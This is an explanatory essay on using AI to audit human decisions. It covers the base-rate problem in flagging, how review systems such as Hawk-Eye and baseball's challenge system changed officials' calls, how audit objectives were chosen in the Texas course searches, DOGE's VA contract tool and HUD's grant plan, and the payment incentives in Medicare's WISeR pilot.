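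Insight mostly avoids the problem of private information because it checks whether a ruling follows the rules and is consistent with itself. Whatever a judge saw at the hearing, the judge shouldn't limit a man to seated work and then find that he can do a job that requires standing. Because Insight checks only the ruling, it can't establish whether the man is disabled. A judge could wrongly refuse him in a consistent ruling, and a program of this kind would flag nothing. Fewer flagged errors would therefore be weak evidence of better decisions. A stronger test would be whether reviewers send back fewer rulings for reasons the program doesn't check.

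### How public auditors use language models

National audit offices use AI for much of their routine reading. Britain's uses generative AI to help review board minutes, according to *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Auditing*. Germany's, the Bundesrechnungshof, uses data analysis and AI to check large numbers of invoices, according to its *Efficient auditing of taxpayers' money by using data analysis* (2024). Indonesia's audit board runs a system that looks for unusual patterns in state companies, such as odd rates of ticket refunds. Wuryantiningsih, an official there, says the system identifies risks and is "not a tool for generating findings".

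Dutch businesses that use a lot of energy must by law take every energy-saving measure that pays for itself within five years. The government also subsidises such measures, so it may be paying businesses to do what they already have to do. In *Using AI and Data Analysis in a Performance Audit to Determine Overlap* (Ligthart, Lampers and colleagues, 2026), Dutch auditors write that they "relied heavily on AI" to analyse the data and map this overlap.

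The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Energy-saving obligation in combination with financial incentives* (2026) covers 17 financial incentive schemes. Four definitely overlapped with the energy-saving obligation, and four more may have. The auditors estimated that the overlapping spending in 2023 was between €9.6 million and €51.4 million, out of €1.1 billion. Even the higher figure is less than 5% of the total, so the audit mostly cleared the ministers of a suspicion that earlier studies had raised.

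The range is wide because of gaps in the records. *Energiebesparing stimuleren of verplichten?* (2026), the full Dutch report, explains that the higher figure counts all subsidies for measures on the official list of obligatory ones, while the lower figure counts only those paid to businesses known to fall under the obligation. The auditors identified those businesses from reports that businesses have to file, but in 2023 only 44% had filed one. In the scheme for sports clubs, the data showed that a club had received money for insulation but not whether it had insulated its cavity walls, which is obligatory, or its floors, which isn't. A better language model wouldn't narrow the range, because nobody had written these facts down.

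The report's appendix on method explains both estimates but doesn't mention AI or give its error rate. A minister who wanted to dispute the figures would need to know how often the software had matched a subsidy to the wrong measure. The auditors also didn't check individual grants in the schemes that had safeguards against overlap, because checking grants to thousands of businesses would have taken too long. AI may make that check feasible, and it would test whether the safeguards work in practice.

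The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general-purpose chatbot, in inspections of healthcare facilities. The office uses it to review interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire answers and physical observations, according to *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* (Graham, 2026). A year earlier, the office's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategies* (2025) described tools for transcribing and summarising interviews.

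The same office has criticised how the department's clinicians use the same chatbot. VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined its use in patient care and medical notes. The review found that the department hadn't classed Copilot Chat as a high-impact use of AI, a label that brings requirements such as testing before deployment, and that the department's leaders compared the chatbot to a search engine. U.S. Medicine quotes a warning that generative AI can produce inaccurate outputs, "including omissions".

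Omissions are just as risky in an inspection. An inspector can check each statement in a summary against the transcript, but if the chatbot leaves out a nurse's complaint about a locked medicine cabinet, nothing in the summary points the inspector to it. The office can learn how often this happens only if people read some of the transcripts in full. That takes time, and *Trump's IG pick at the VA is 'watering down' oversight* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the office has growing workforce problems.

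### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, 100 of them improper, and a program flags 90% of the improper decisions and 5% of the 9,900 sound ones. It would raise 90 correct flags and 495 mistaken ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct.

As with the hypothetical parole board, mistaken flags outnumber correct ones because most decisions are sound. This is the *base-rate problem*, and the base rate here is 1%, the share of all decisions that are improper. Changing one number at a time shows what matters most:

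| Program and agency | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Catches all the improper decisions | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Wrongly flags only 1% of sound decisions | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| Agency makes 1,000 improper decisions | 900 | 450 | 67% |

Reducing mistaken flags helps far more than catching every improper decision, and when problems are rare, the rate of mistaken flags has to be tiny. In Santa Clara County, where about one page in 700 contained a covenant, a program that wrongly flagged 5% of the other pages would have given county staff about 260,000 pages to read unnecessarily.

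The program is still useful in the first case. If a proper check takes an hour, the staff need 585 hours, or about 15 weeks of one person's time, to find 90 improper decisions. That is six and a half hours for each one, compared with about 100 if they read files at random. But an agency that buys the program without paying for the checks will have a long list of suspects, most of them innocent, and nobody to clear them.

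Some kinds of flag take longer to check than others. A clerk needs about a minute to look up a citation that Insight has flagged, and a mistaken flag does little harm. A parole refusal takes far longer because the reader may have to read 140 pages of transcript. If the staff can't read every flagged case, they should start with those where the program is most confident, provided someone has tested whether its more confident flags are more often right.

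The people who check the flags also make mistakes. Suppose they judge four out of five files correctly, whether the decision was improper or sound. They will confirm 72 of the 90 correct flags but also 99 of the 495 mistaken ones, so more than half of the decisions they confirm as improper will have been sound. A second reader would remove many of these errors, but only if that reader works from the file without knowing the first reader's conclusion. A second program may help less than it seems to, because it will probably be missing the same private information.

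After seeing several mistaken flags for every correct one, tired staff may also start to dismiss every flag after a glance. Others may give in to automation bias and confirm them all.

Improper decisions that the program misses are harder to find than proper ones it flags by mistake. In the example, the program misses ten improper decisions among the 9,415 it didn't flag. A random sample of 500 of these would more likely than not contain none of the ten, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the program had missed nothing. A better test is to plant invented cases with known faults among the real ones and count how many the program catches, though it may do better on invented faults than on real ones.

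This matters more when a flag can cost somebody money. The US health department plans to use AI to analyse the yearly audits that states, universities and charities must submit if they spend at least $1 million a year in federal funds. Newsday reports that those who don't file, or don't resolve the problems in their audits, could lose funding. It also reports that the administration has already admitted to a major mistake in data it used to help justify a fraud investigation in New York. A small charity flagged by mistake may have to spend weeks proving that its accounts were in order, and the 15% figure doesn't include that time.

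## Do people decide better when a machine checks them?

Most of the judges, doctors and police officers in these studies didn't know that a model would later examine their decisions. Once an institution has an AI auditor, its staff do know, and this may change how they decide. They may take more care because somebody could expose their mistakes, or less care because they expect the machine to catch them. They may also make as many mistakes as before, but of a different kind. The best evidence comes from professional sport, where cameras have checked officials for more than two decades.

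### Why tennis is a good test

In March 2006 professional tennis began to use Hawk-Eye, a system of six to ten cameras that reconstructs where each ball landed. Officials still called every ball in or out without seeing the system's result. A player could challenge a call, and a screen in the stadium then showed where the ball had landed. If the official was wrong, Hawk-Eye's result replaced the call, which makes this a case of algorithmic review, where a machine can reverse a decision. Each player had two or three challenges per set and lost one only if the official was right.

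*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) studied how review affected the calls that tennis officials made before any correction. Tennis avoids most of the problems that make judges hard to audit. The benchmark is clear, because a ball is either in or out, and an official has no private information that could justify the wrong call. The selective labels problem doesn't arise, because Hawk-Eye recorded every bounce whether or not anyone challenged the call. Its average error was 3.6 mm, small next to a ball 67 mm wide. At some tournaments, Hawk-Eye had also recorded matches before players could challenge calls, so the researchers could measure officials' mistakes in the same way with and without review.

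The data cover 698 men's singles matches, 109 without review and 589 with it. The records show where each ball bounced and who won the point, but not what the official called, so the researchers had to infer the calls. For example, if a player hit the ball out and still won the point, the official must have called it in. The researchers used a separate list of challenges to recover the calls that Hawk-Eye had overturned. To check their method, they watched videos of 43 matches containing 144 challenges. Their program had matched 136 of these to the right point.

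Wrongly calling a ball out can cause more trouble than wrongly calling it in. If an official calls a ball in during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the challenger wins the point. If an official wrongly calls a ball out, the call stops the rally, and nobody can know how it would have ended. The chair umpire, who oversees the match, then has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision too. An official who wants to avoid a dispute therefore has a reason to call doubtful balls in.

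### Fewer of one mistake, more of the other

Officials started calling more close balls "in" with review. Without it, they wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, and with it this rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside the line, the rate of mistaken "out" calls was 4.1 points lower with review. These estimates adjust for the ball's speed and distance from the line, the score and the importance of the match.

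Taken alone, the 4.1-point fall could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger when Almog and colleagues compare the change just outside the line with the average change in the first 40 mm inside it. The two changes differ by 14.5 points, and a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if review had no effect. But review was not assigned to tournaments at random, and most of the matches without it came earlier. Among tournaments that had matches both with and without review, the difference shrinks to 10.2 points, and with so few matches it could be due to chance. The direction of the change is therefore more certain than its size.

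Officials' behaviour during matches supports the same explanation. After Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, officials became more likely to call later close balls "in". After it reversed an "in" call, they became less likely to do so, though by a smaller amount.

Umpires seem to have cared more about the trouble a reversal could cause than about the number of reversals. Within 100 mm of the line, challenges corrected 34% of mistaken "in" calls but only 22% of mistaken "out" calls, so an umpire who wanted as few reversals as possible would have called more doubtful balls out. Instead, umpires called more of them in. A senior official told the researchers that nobody had instructed umpires to do this.

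Review doesn't seem to have made officials careless or reliant on the machine to catch their mistakes. Within 100 mm of the line, their rate of initial mistakes fell by 1.1 percentage points from 13.6%, which is only weak evidence that they became more accurate. Press accounts of the study were more positive. Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires’ Calls?* (2024) reported an 8% drop in the mistake rate, a figure from an earlier version of the study. The 1.1-point fall in the latest version is also a relative drop of about 8%, but it isn't statistically significant.

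The average also combines different results for serves and other shots. For serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the mistake rate rose by 7.3 percentage points from about 32%. For other shots within 100 mm, it fell by 2.3 percentage points, though the evidence for this is weaker. Serves averaged 150 km/h and other shots 83 km/h, so extra attention may help only when the ball is slow enough. On the fastest balls, officials may be able to change which call they favor when unsure, but not see the ball any better.

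Calling more balls in also happened to correct an older imbalance between the two kinds of mistake. Without review, officials made 217 mistaken "out" calls and 147 mistaken "in" calls within 100 mm of the line. With review, they made 890 mistaken "out" calls and 879 mistaken "in" calls over many more matches. In another job, the wish to avoid awkward reversals might make an existing imbalance worse.

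### What the review was worth

An organisation thinking of buying a review system might look at its staff's past mistakes and work out how many the machine would have corrected. This gives the wrong answer if staff decide differently once they have the system. Almog and colleagues compare the two calculations, using the number of mistakes per 100 calls within 100 mm of the line:

| Mistakes per 100 close calls | Wrongly "in" | Wrongly "out" | Total |
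|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| After corrections, if officials had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Officials' own mistakes under review | 6.2 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| After corrections, as officials really behaved | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

If officials had kept calling balls as before, review would have removed 3.7 mistakes per 100 calls. Mistakes actually fell by 4.9 per 100 calls, because officials also made fewer to begin with. If every mistake does the same harm and corrections cost nothing, review is therefore worth about 32% more than it seems when this change in behaviour is ignored. Almog and colleagues give the example of paying $50,000 to run Hawk-Eye on one court for a week, assuming 625 close calls. To justify that charge, each mistake left uncorrected would have to cost at least $2,174 if the change in officials' behaviour is ignored, but only $1,645 if it is included.

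The change in behaviour can also make review worth less. Compared with the simpler calculation, it left 0.4 more mistaken "in" calls per 100 and 1.6 fewer mistaken "out" calls. If a remaining mistaken "in" call does more than about four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call, the extra "in" mistakes do more harm than the avoided "out" mistakes would have done. Review would still be better than none, since both kinds of mistake became less common than before, but it might no longer be worth its price.

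Correcting a mistake may also fail to undo the harm. Replaying a point doesn't restore the rally that the official stopped, and freeing a prisoner who was wrongly refused release doesn't give back the time in prison. If a corrected mistake does as much harm as an uncorrected one, review has no value under the simpler calculation, and its only benefit is that officials make 1.4 fewer mistakes per 100 calls.

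These calculations illustrate the method better than they measure Hawk-Eye's benefit. They use raw rates, unadjusted for differences between the matches. Nearly all of the extra 32% comes from the fall in officials' own mistakes, and that fall may be due to chance.

### Watching without overruling

Hawk-Eye could reverse a call, but many AI auditors would only report on decisions. Baseball has used this weaker kind of check. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above the plate, and a ball if it didn't. According to SABR's *Umpire Analytics*, the baseball executive Sandy Alderson once asked team officials to chart pitches by hand, which produced the league's first well-known direct evaluation of umpires' strike zones. The league later installed a camera system called QuesTec in some ballparks to grade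 umpires, but the system didn't change any calls.

In *Strike Three*, Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues (2011) analysed every pitch from the 2004 to 2006 seasons and found that umpires called fewer strikes for pitchers of a different race or ethnicity, but mainly where few people were checking them. University of Texas at Austin's *Umpires likely to favor pitchers of the same race or ethnicity* (2007) reports that the bias diminished in ballparks with electronic monitoring and at well-attended games. It also diminished when the batter already had three balls or two strikes, so that the next call could end his turn. Since crowds and decisive calls had a similar effect to electronic monitoring, umpires may have been reacting to scrutiny in general and not to the technology.

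Pitchers seem to have adapted too. When they expected bias, they threw more pitches that left the umpire little to judge, such as fastballs over the plate. This made minority pitchers' performance figures worse than they should have been. An auditor who used those figures as a benchmark for fair pay would therefore build the umpires' bias into it.

Birnbaum (2010) examined an early version of the study in *Is There Racial Bias Among Umpires?* and wrote that he was "not so sure" that the bias was widespread.

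In basketball, publicity may have been enough to change referees' behaviour. The economists Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers had found that referees called relatively more fouls against players of a different race, and newspapers reported the finding widely in May 2007. In *Awareness Reduces Racial Bias*, Pope, Price and Wolfers (2018) found that the bias had continued after the period covered by the first study but disappeared after the press coverage. They think referees most likely corrected themselves once they knew about the bias.

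This case is the closest of these to a published audit, since nobody reversed a call or accused a particular referee. But two months after the press reports, news broke that the referee Tim Donaghy had bet on games, and all referees came under much closer scrutiny, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from learning about the bias.

### Baseball's challenge system

In 2026 Major League Baseball adopted a system similar to the one in tennis. The league had been testing automated calls in lower leagues since 2019, according to *Inside Baseball* (2026), and 47% of fans preferred a challenge system over both human umpires alone and full automation. Each team starts a game with two challenges and keeps any that succeed. In the first season the system overturned 54% of the calls that players challenged, according to *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026).

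In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.1 million calls from 2015 to August 2026. They measured where umpires drew the edge of the strike zone, which shows bias, and how blurred that edge was, which shows noise. An umpire who always calls strikes up to an inch outside the zone is biased but consistent, while one who calls the same borderline pitch a strike one day and a ball the next is noisy.

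In 2026 the edge of the umpires' strike zone moved inwards, towards the machine's zone, by more than expected from the trend since 2015, but it became no sharper than expected. Umpires therefore seem to have changed their bias much more than their noise. Compared with the average for earlier seasons, they called between a third and a half fewer strikes on pitches just outside the machine's zone, depending on the type of pitch. But they didn't generally get better at recognising strikes just inside it. On changeups, they wrongly called balls on 36% more of these pitches.

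The threat of a challenge may not explain all of these changes. The league introduced a new definition of the strike zone in the same season, and every umpire started under the new system at once, so there was no comparison group. Lee and colleagues measured all the seasons against one fixed zone, but umpires may still have changed where they called the edge because of the new definition.

Lee and colleagues also found that when the machine's correction showed that an umpire's zone was too small on one side, the umpire enlarged it on that side for the rest of the game. By the start of the umpire's next game, the researchers could no longer detect any change, though they could have missed a small one. Some longstanding habits changed more than others. Umpires had given star batters a smaller zone than other batters, and this gap narrowed in 2026. But they still used a larger zone when the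 batter had three balls and no strikes than when the batter had two strikes and no balls.

The threat of a challenge may also affect the two teams differently. Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Michopoulos and others, *Avoiding Being Caught*, which found that unequal pressure from challenges can shift where umpires draw the line during a game. If so, being able to appeal may help a team even on calls it never challenges.

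Many mistakes also went uncorrected. When a call was wrong by one to three inches and the team still had a challenge, batters challenged it about 19% to 30% of the time, and pitchers and catchers about 31% to 65% of the time. Umpires therefore learned about only the mistakes that players chose to challenge.

### Does it matter that the checker is a machine?

Neither sport shows whether officials were reacting to an algorithm or simply to being checked, because no human reviewer did the same job for comparison. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, separated the two in an experiment. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, and told about half that ChatGPT would judge the captions and the rest that a graduate student would. Each caption in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar, whoever the judge was.

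Workers who expected ChatGPT to judge them wrote longer captions (251 characters on average, versus 229) and spent less time on them. They also pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, compared with 10.4% for the other workers, which suggests they got more help from tools such as chatbots. Among captions of the same length, both ChatGPT and the graduate students gave theirs lower grades.

However, without the adjustment for length, ChatGPT still preferred the captions written for a human judge, but the graduate students slightly preferred those written for ChatGPT, mainly because more of them contained pasted text. So workers clearly changed how they worked, but whether the work got worse depends on how much credit a longer caption deserves.

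One reason may be that people care less about a machine's approval. On a scale of one to five, workers judged by a human rated their happiness about a high score 4.41 on average, compared with 4.09 for those judged by ChatGPT. An employer might still choose the machine because it is much cheaper. Grading all the captions cost $11.67 with ChatGPT and $6,480 with the graduate students.

People may also accept a harsher judgment from a machine. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), human managers gave the top rating to 46% of the work they evaluated, while AI managers gave it to about 1%. The AI managers also paid less, but the workers didn't lose motivation. If staff react the same way to an AI auditor, a lack of complaints wouldn't show that the auditor was fair. But the workers in the study were doing short online tasks, and a doctor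 whose career depends on an audit may be much less accepting.

### From line calls to bail decisions

People avoid the mistakes that a check makes most unpleasant for them, and this is the finding most likely to apply outside sport. In bail, an audit based on recorded outcomes would expose mainly mistaken releases, and judges might respond by detaining more people. David Almog similarly predicts in Kellogg Insight that judges "might be biased to release fewer people" if an algorithm could overrule releases. An auditor that also flagged the detention of low-risk defendants would give judges a reason to avoid that mistake too. None of these studies tested either prediction on judges.

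Other findings may not carry over so well. Almog and colleagues expect theirs to apply mainly where the reviewing algorithm is highly accurate, as Hawk-Eye was. An official can hardly argue with a picture of the ball, but a judge can reasonably reply that a risk score missed something. A line judge can also do little to avoid being overruled by Hawk-Eye except make the right call, while a caseworker has time to write a file that will look good to an auditor.

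Officials in tennis and baseball learned of a mistake within moments, but a parole board may wait years to see how a decision turned out. If a correction on the field has no detectable effect by the next game, flagging one old case may not change a board member's habits. The change among basketball referees seems to have lasted longer, perhaps because they learned about a pattern in their decisions instead of a single bad call. This is some reason to tell people about such patterns as well as individual mistakes, although the evidence comes from one league.

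An institution also has to decide whose cases the machine will check. If the machine checks only appealed decisions, people with good lawyers will get more of their cases checked than people who don't know they can appeal. Staff might then take more care with people who seem likely to appeal. Checking every case, or a random sample, would avoid this and give staff a more accurate picture of their mistakes.

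To find out how its staff respond to being checked, an institution needs a record of their decisions from before the checks began. Tennis had one because Hawk-Eye was recording matches before players could challenge calls. A court or agency could run its auditor on decisions from earlier years, then compare them with the decisions staff make once they know about the auditor. It should count each kind of mistake separately and use the original decisions, before any corrections. Otherwise it might see fewer mistakes in the final results and not notice that its staff had begun to make more of the most harmful kind.

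## Who chooses what the auditor looks for?

The rules of tennis define when a ball is out, so officials knew what Hawk-Eye was checking, but no rule book defines a wasteful contract or a biased university course as clearly. Somebody has to decide what counts as wasteful or biased before an AI auditor can look for it, and that decision largely determines what the audit finds.

### What goes into an audit objective

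Carrying out an audit objective such as "find misuse of grants" requires several choices. Suppose a housing ministry wants to audit the organisations it funds. It first has to decide what it means by misuse, which could be theft or merely paying too much for honest work. If it means theft, it needs a measure, such as the share of payments that have no invoice. This measure is rough, because an invoice may be missing through carelessness, and a competent thief can forge one. The ministry also has to choose which records to read. Bank statements can show that a builder was paid, but someone has to visit to find out whether he mended the roof.

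A badly chosen measure can do harm that nobody intended. In one well-known case, American hospitals used a commercial program to select patients for extra help with complex illnesses. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Sendhil Mullainathan and two co-authors found that the program used predicted health spending as a measure of health need. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Anyone who checked only whether the program predicted spending accurately would have missed the problem. The program scored patients and didn't audit doctors, but an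 auditor could also rely on a badly chosen measure.

The ministry then needs a threshold. Suppose it funds 800 small charities and 200 large housing bodies, and flags those with too many payments that lack an invoice:

| Payments without an invoice | Small charities flagged | Large bodies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20% | 40 | 0 |
| More than 10% | 80 | 20 |
| More than 5% | 120 | 120 |

At a 20% threshold, the ministry might conclude that only small charities have a problem. At 5%, it would flag 60% of the large bodies and 15% of the charities. A charity that makes ten payments and loses three invoices is well above every threshold in the table, while a large body that makes 10,000 payments and loses 600 invoices exceeds only the lowest.

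The best threshold for flagging a payment depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If the auditor can estimate the chance that a payment is improper, it should flag the payment when that chance exceeds *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the cost of a mistaken flag and *M* is the cost of missing an improper payment. Suppose a miss costs $9,500. If a mistaken flag costs only $500 in staff time, the auditor should flag any payment with more than a 5% chance of being improper. If the flag also holds up a charity's funding and costs the charity another $9,000, the threshold rises to 50%. A ministry that counts only its own costs will choose 5%, and charities will pay $9,000 of the $9,500 that each mistaken flag costs.

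### Searching for feminism in Texas

In September 2025, Korry Castillo, chief strategy officer of the Texas A&M University System, asked an AI tool how many courses at one of its universities discussed feminism. According to emails obtained by The Texas Tribune, she got a different number each time she reworded the question.

Castillo was preparing an audit of courses at all 12 of the system's universities. A lesson on gender identity at the main campus had angered conservatives, the university had fired the professor, and its president had resigned. Officials said the lesson hadn't matched the course's catalogue description, and that the audit would ensure students knew what they were signing up for.

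Counting courses that discuss feminism doesn't test this. A course called Feminist Philosophy that discusses feminism every week matches its description, but the search would still find it. To detect a mismatch, the tool would have to compare each syllabus with the catalogue, and even that comparison wouldn't show what the lecturer said in class. The emails suggest that the audit also had another objective, because staff were searching syllabuses and course descriptions for words that might raise concerns under new rules on teaching about race and gender. The university system's board of regents had required university presidents to approve any course that could be seen as advocating "race and gender ideology".

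Experts told the Tribune that small changes in wording can change a chatbot's answer, and that users can push it towards the answer they want. But some of the variation may have come from the question itself. A course might mention feminism once, spend a week on it or be entirely about it, and "discuss" could cover any of these. A better model might count more consistently, but the university would still have to decide what to count.

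Administrators said that people would make all the decisions. James Hallmark, a vice chancellor, promised "consistent, evidence-based criteria", and a spokesman said that staff were still testing the tool, including with misleading prompts. The regents also have a claim to oversee courses because a new state law gives them more authority over what public universities teach.

But the people making the decisions will probably spend most of their time on courses the search finds, so the search terms matter a great deal. Castillo expected about 20 employees to run hundreds of searches each semester, and told colleagues she would share the terms in person or by phone instead of by email. The university system didn't give the Tribune a list of the terms. Martin Peterson, a Texas A&M philosopher who studies the ethics of technology, said that nobody had consulted the faculty, including the university's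 AI council, about the tool. Peterson opposed the audit in general but thought such a tool might be useful if the university did the necessary research first. Chris Gilliard, co-director of the Critical Internet Studies Institute, saw an attempt to take control of education away from professors.

In October 2025, Texas State University administrators flagged 280 courses and told faculty to remove wording that wasn't neutral. They discouraged words such as "dismantling" and "decolonizing", and suggested renaming "Combating Racism in Healthcare" to something like "Race and Public Health in America". They also gave faculty a prompt for having an AI writing assistant identify signs of advocacy or ideological commitment in a course description and write three versions without them.

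The university called its review thorough but wouldn't explain how it had chosen the 280 courses or who had written the standard of neutrality. Faculty had until 10 December to finish. Aimee Villarreal, an anthropologist who leads the campus chapter of a professors' association, said the risk of losing courses from the spring schedule pressured them to comply. The title "Combating Racism in Healthcare" takes a position, as would "Preventing Heart Disease". An AI assistant can find both, but somebody has to decide which positions a university course may take for granted.

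### Contracts to "munch"

In February 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk, sent the VA a software engineer, Sahil Lavingia, who had no experience in health care or government. ProPublica reports that he finished the first version of an AI tool for the review on his second day.

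The tool gave an AI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the contract's value, then judged whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. Its instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, and to flag diversity programmes, various "soft services" and work that VA staff could do themselves. ProPublica obtained the instructions and found that they left important terms undefined, including "DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and didn't explain how to tell whether a price was reasonable.

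DOGE's AI tool flagged more than 2,000 Veterans Affairs contracts. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were available in public databases. Its opening instructions, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, exempted computer infrastructure that directly supported patient care. Yet the tool flagged several contracts for internet service, describing one as "multiple layers removed" from care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients, because it found none of the details it was searching for and classified the work as administrative anyway.

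A better model that read whole contracts would have avoided some of these errors. Lavingia said he had to use an older one because the VA had already signed a contract for it. But even an excellent model would have had to guess what "directly" meant. Hospitals need internet access and safe lifts to treat patients, so a strict reading would let the VA cancel contracts it needs, while a loose one would protect nearly all of them.

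Lavingia also added clarifications after seeing the tool's mistakes, but ProPublica found that these dealt only with cases where the tool had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia thought that one group of clarifications probably followed a complaint from a DOGE colleague that the tool wasn't aggressive enough. Correcting only this kind of mistake has the same effect as lowering the threshold for flagging a contract. In practice, this meant that missing a saving counted as worse than losing a service that a hospital needed, although nobody seems to have discussed whether that was right.

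Lavingia said he would never recommend simply following his code's output. He gave VA staff a list with the munchable contracts at the top, and said the department cancelled nothing without human review. The VA said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times, and called the exercise a "commonsense precedent". Democratic members of a Senate committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts, according to ProPublica. Even if the tool had flagged all of them, about two-thirds of the flagged contracts would have survived, so the reviewers evidently didn't cancel everything it flagged.

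It is harder to tell how carefully they checked the rest. ProPublica found at least two dozen contracts that the tool had flagged and the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. The VA might have cancelled some of these anyway. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited them to 255 characters. If the same limits applied to flagged contracts, staff would have had little chance to correct the tool's mistakes.

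### Every cheque a grantee writes

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has proposed a much larger audit. HUD gives out about $77 billion in grants a year, and its acting chief financial officer, Irving Dennis, told a Senate committee in July 2026 that the department doesn't know how recipients spend the money. He plans to use AI to collect the invoice or contract behind every payment recipients make. The stated aim is to eliminate waste, fraud and abuse, according to FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026). Recipients would also submit proof of payment and their agreements with consultants and other organisations, according to Housing Online.

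An auditor should learn more from these records than from the first pages of a contract. But fraud and waste need different measures. A program might detect a forged invoice by comparing it with the proof of payment. To find waste, it would need an estimate of what a repair should cost. *HUD is Planning on Hobbling Federal Financial Assistance for Housing* (Hanes, 2026), a critical account, quotes HUD documents that propose using software to look for price discrepancies. Such software could flag an honest bill from a charity in a remote town, where a plumber may cost more than in a city.

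The National Association of Housing and Redevelopment Officials called checking such detailed data for every recipient "an impossible task". That objection is weaker now that a program can read millions of invoices. But people would still have to check the payments it flags, and with so many payments, even a low error rate would produce many mistaken flags. The association also argued that HUD has no authority to examine recipients' accounting software and payroll systems. Hanes adds that recipients already undergo independent audits and that their invoices may contain private information, such as medical payments for people who have escaped domestic violence.

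HUD estimates that the reporting would cost its 30,000 recipients about $8.8 million a year, or just under $300 each. Hanes thinks this is far too low, especially for organisations that receive a billion dollars or more. Dennis says he doesn't want to burden recipients and that they could submit their data as rarely as once a quarter. Experts told FedScoop that small organisations might not be able to afford to contest the AI's errors, and that the system could allow politically motivated decisions. Once HUD holds a record of every payment, a later official could search it for something other than fraud, such as payments to groups the government dislikes, without collecting any new data.

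Dennis described a trial with ten recipients as a "great success" and aimed to launch the system on 30 September 2026. Hanes counts nine recipients in the trial and says that HUD hasn't published the results. A month after that target date, HUD was still seeking approval to collect the data, according to *HUD Publishes Notice of Proposed Information Collection for the HUGS Recipient Portal*, a notice from PHADA, an association of housing authority directors. As of early December, there was no public report of a launch.

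### Paying an auditor for what it finds

An auditor's pay can change the objective even when the written rules stay the same. In January 2026, Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors who want to be sure that Medicare will pay for certain treatments must ask in advance, and six technology companies use AI to help assess these requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose companies that had done this work for other insurers, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). WISeR goes beyond diagnosis, because a refusal can stop Medicare from paying.

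The companies must follow Medicare's existing coverage rules rather than write their own standard for a correct decision. Those rules come from laws, regulations and formal decisions about particular treatments. But CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* ties the companies' pay to the money they save, and they earn nothing for approvals. For each qualifying refusal, CMS takes the average cost of the treatment in the region, applies a discount and a payment rate, and adjusts the result for the company's accuracy and speed. If a doctor doesn't ask for approval in advance, the company reviews the bill before Medicare pays it and can earn money by refusing it.

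Suppose a company earns $1,000 for refusing a request that has an even chance of meeting Medicare's rules. If patients or doctors successfully appeal one in five wrongful refusals, the company keeps $900 per refusal on average. Even if they successfully appealed every wrongful refusal, it would keep an average of $500. Withholding the payment after a successful appeal therefore still leaves the company a reason to refuse doubtful requests.

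CMS has other safeguards that might limit wrongful refusals. A licensed clinician must confirm every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the company has to pay for handling each one but can earn only one payment per patient for a given treatment. CMS also audits the companies, and can reduce their pay or remove them from the pilot if they make too many mistakes. Whether this is enough depends on how often the audits catch wrongful refusals, how much those refusals then cost the company, and whether the clinicians are willing to disagree with the software. EFF, the digital rights group that represented the Recon Approach researchers in court, has sued for records about WISeR because the public knows little about the companies' AI systems.

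Paying companies for savings gives them a reason to look hard for waste, which CMS estimates at 25% of all health spending. A company paid a fixed fee for each request would earn just as much by approving everything without reading it. It might be better to have independent doctors judge a random sample of the decisions again and to pay companies for accuracy, counting both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals as errors.

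But even then, the companies would only be looking for treatment that patients don't need. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors also overlook patients who need care. Nobody in the pilot earns anything by finding those patients. Price may also be a bigger source of waste than unnecessary treatment. Most of the spending covered by the pilot goes on skin substitutes, and KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* attributes the growth in that spending largely to rising prices. Checking whether each patient qualifies for the treatment does little about its price.

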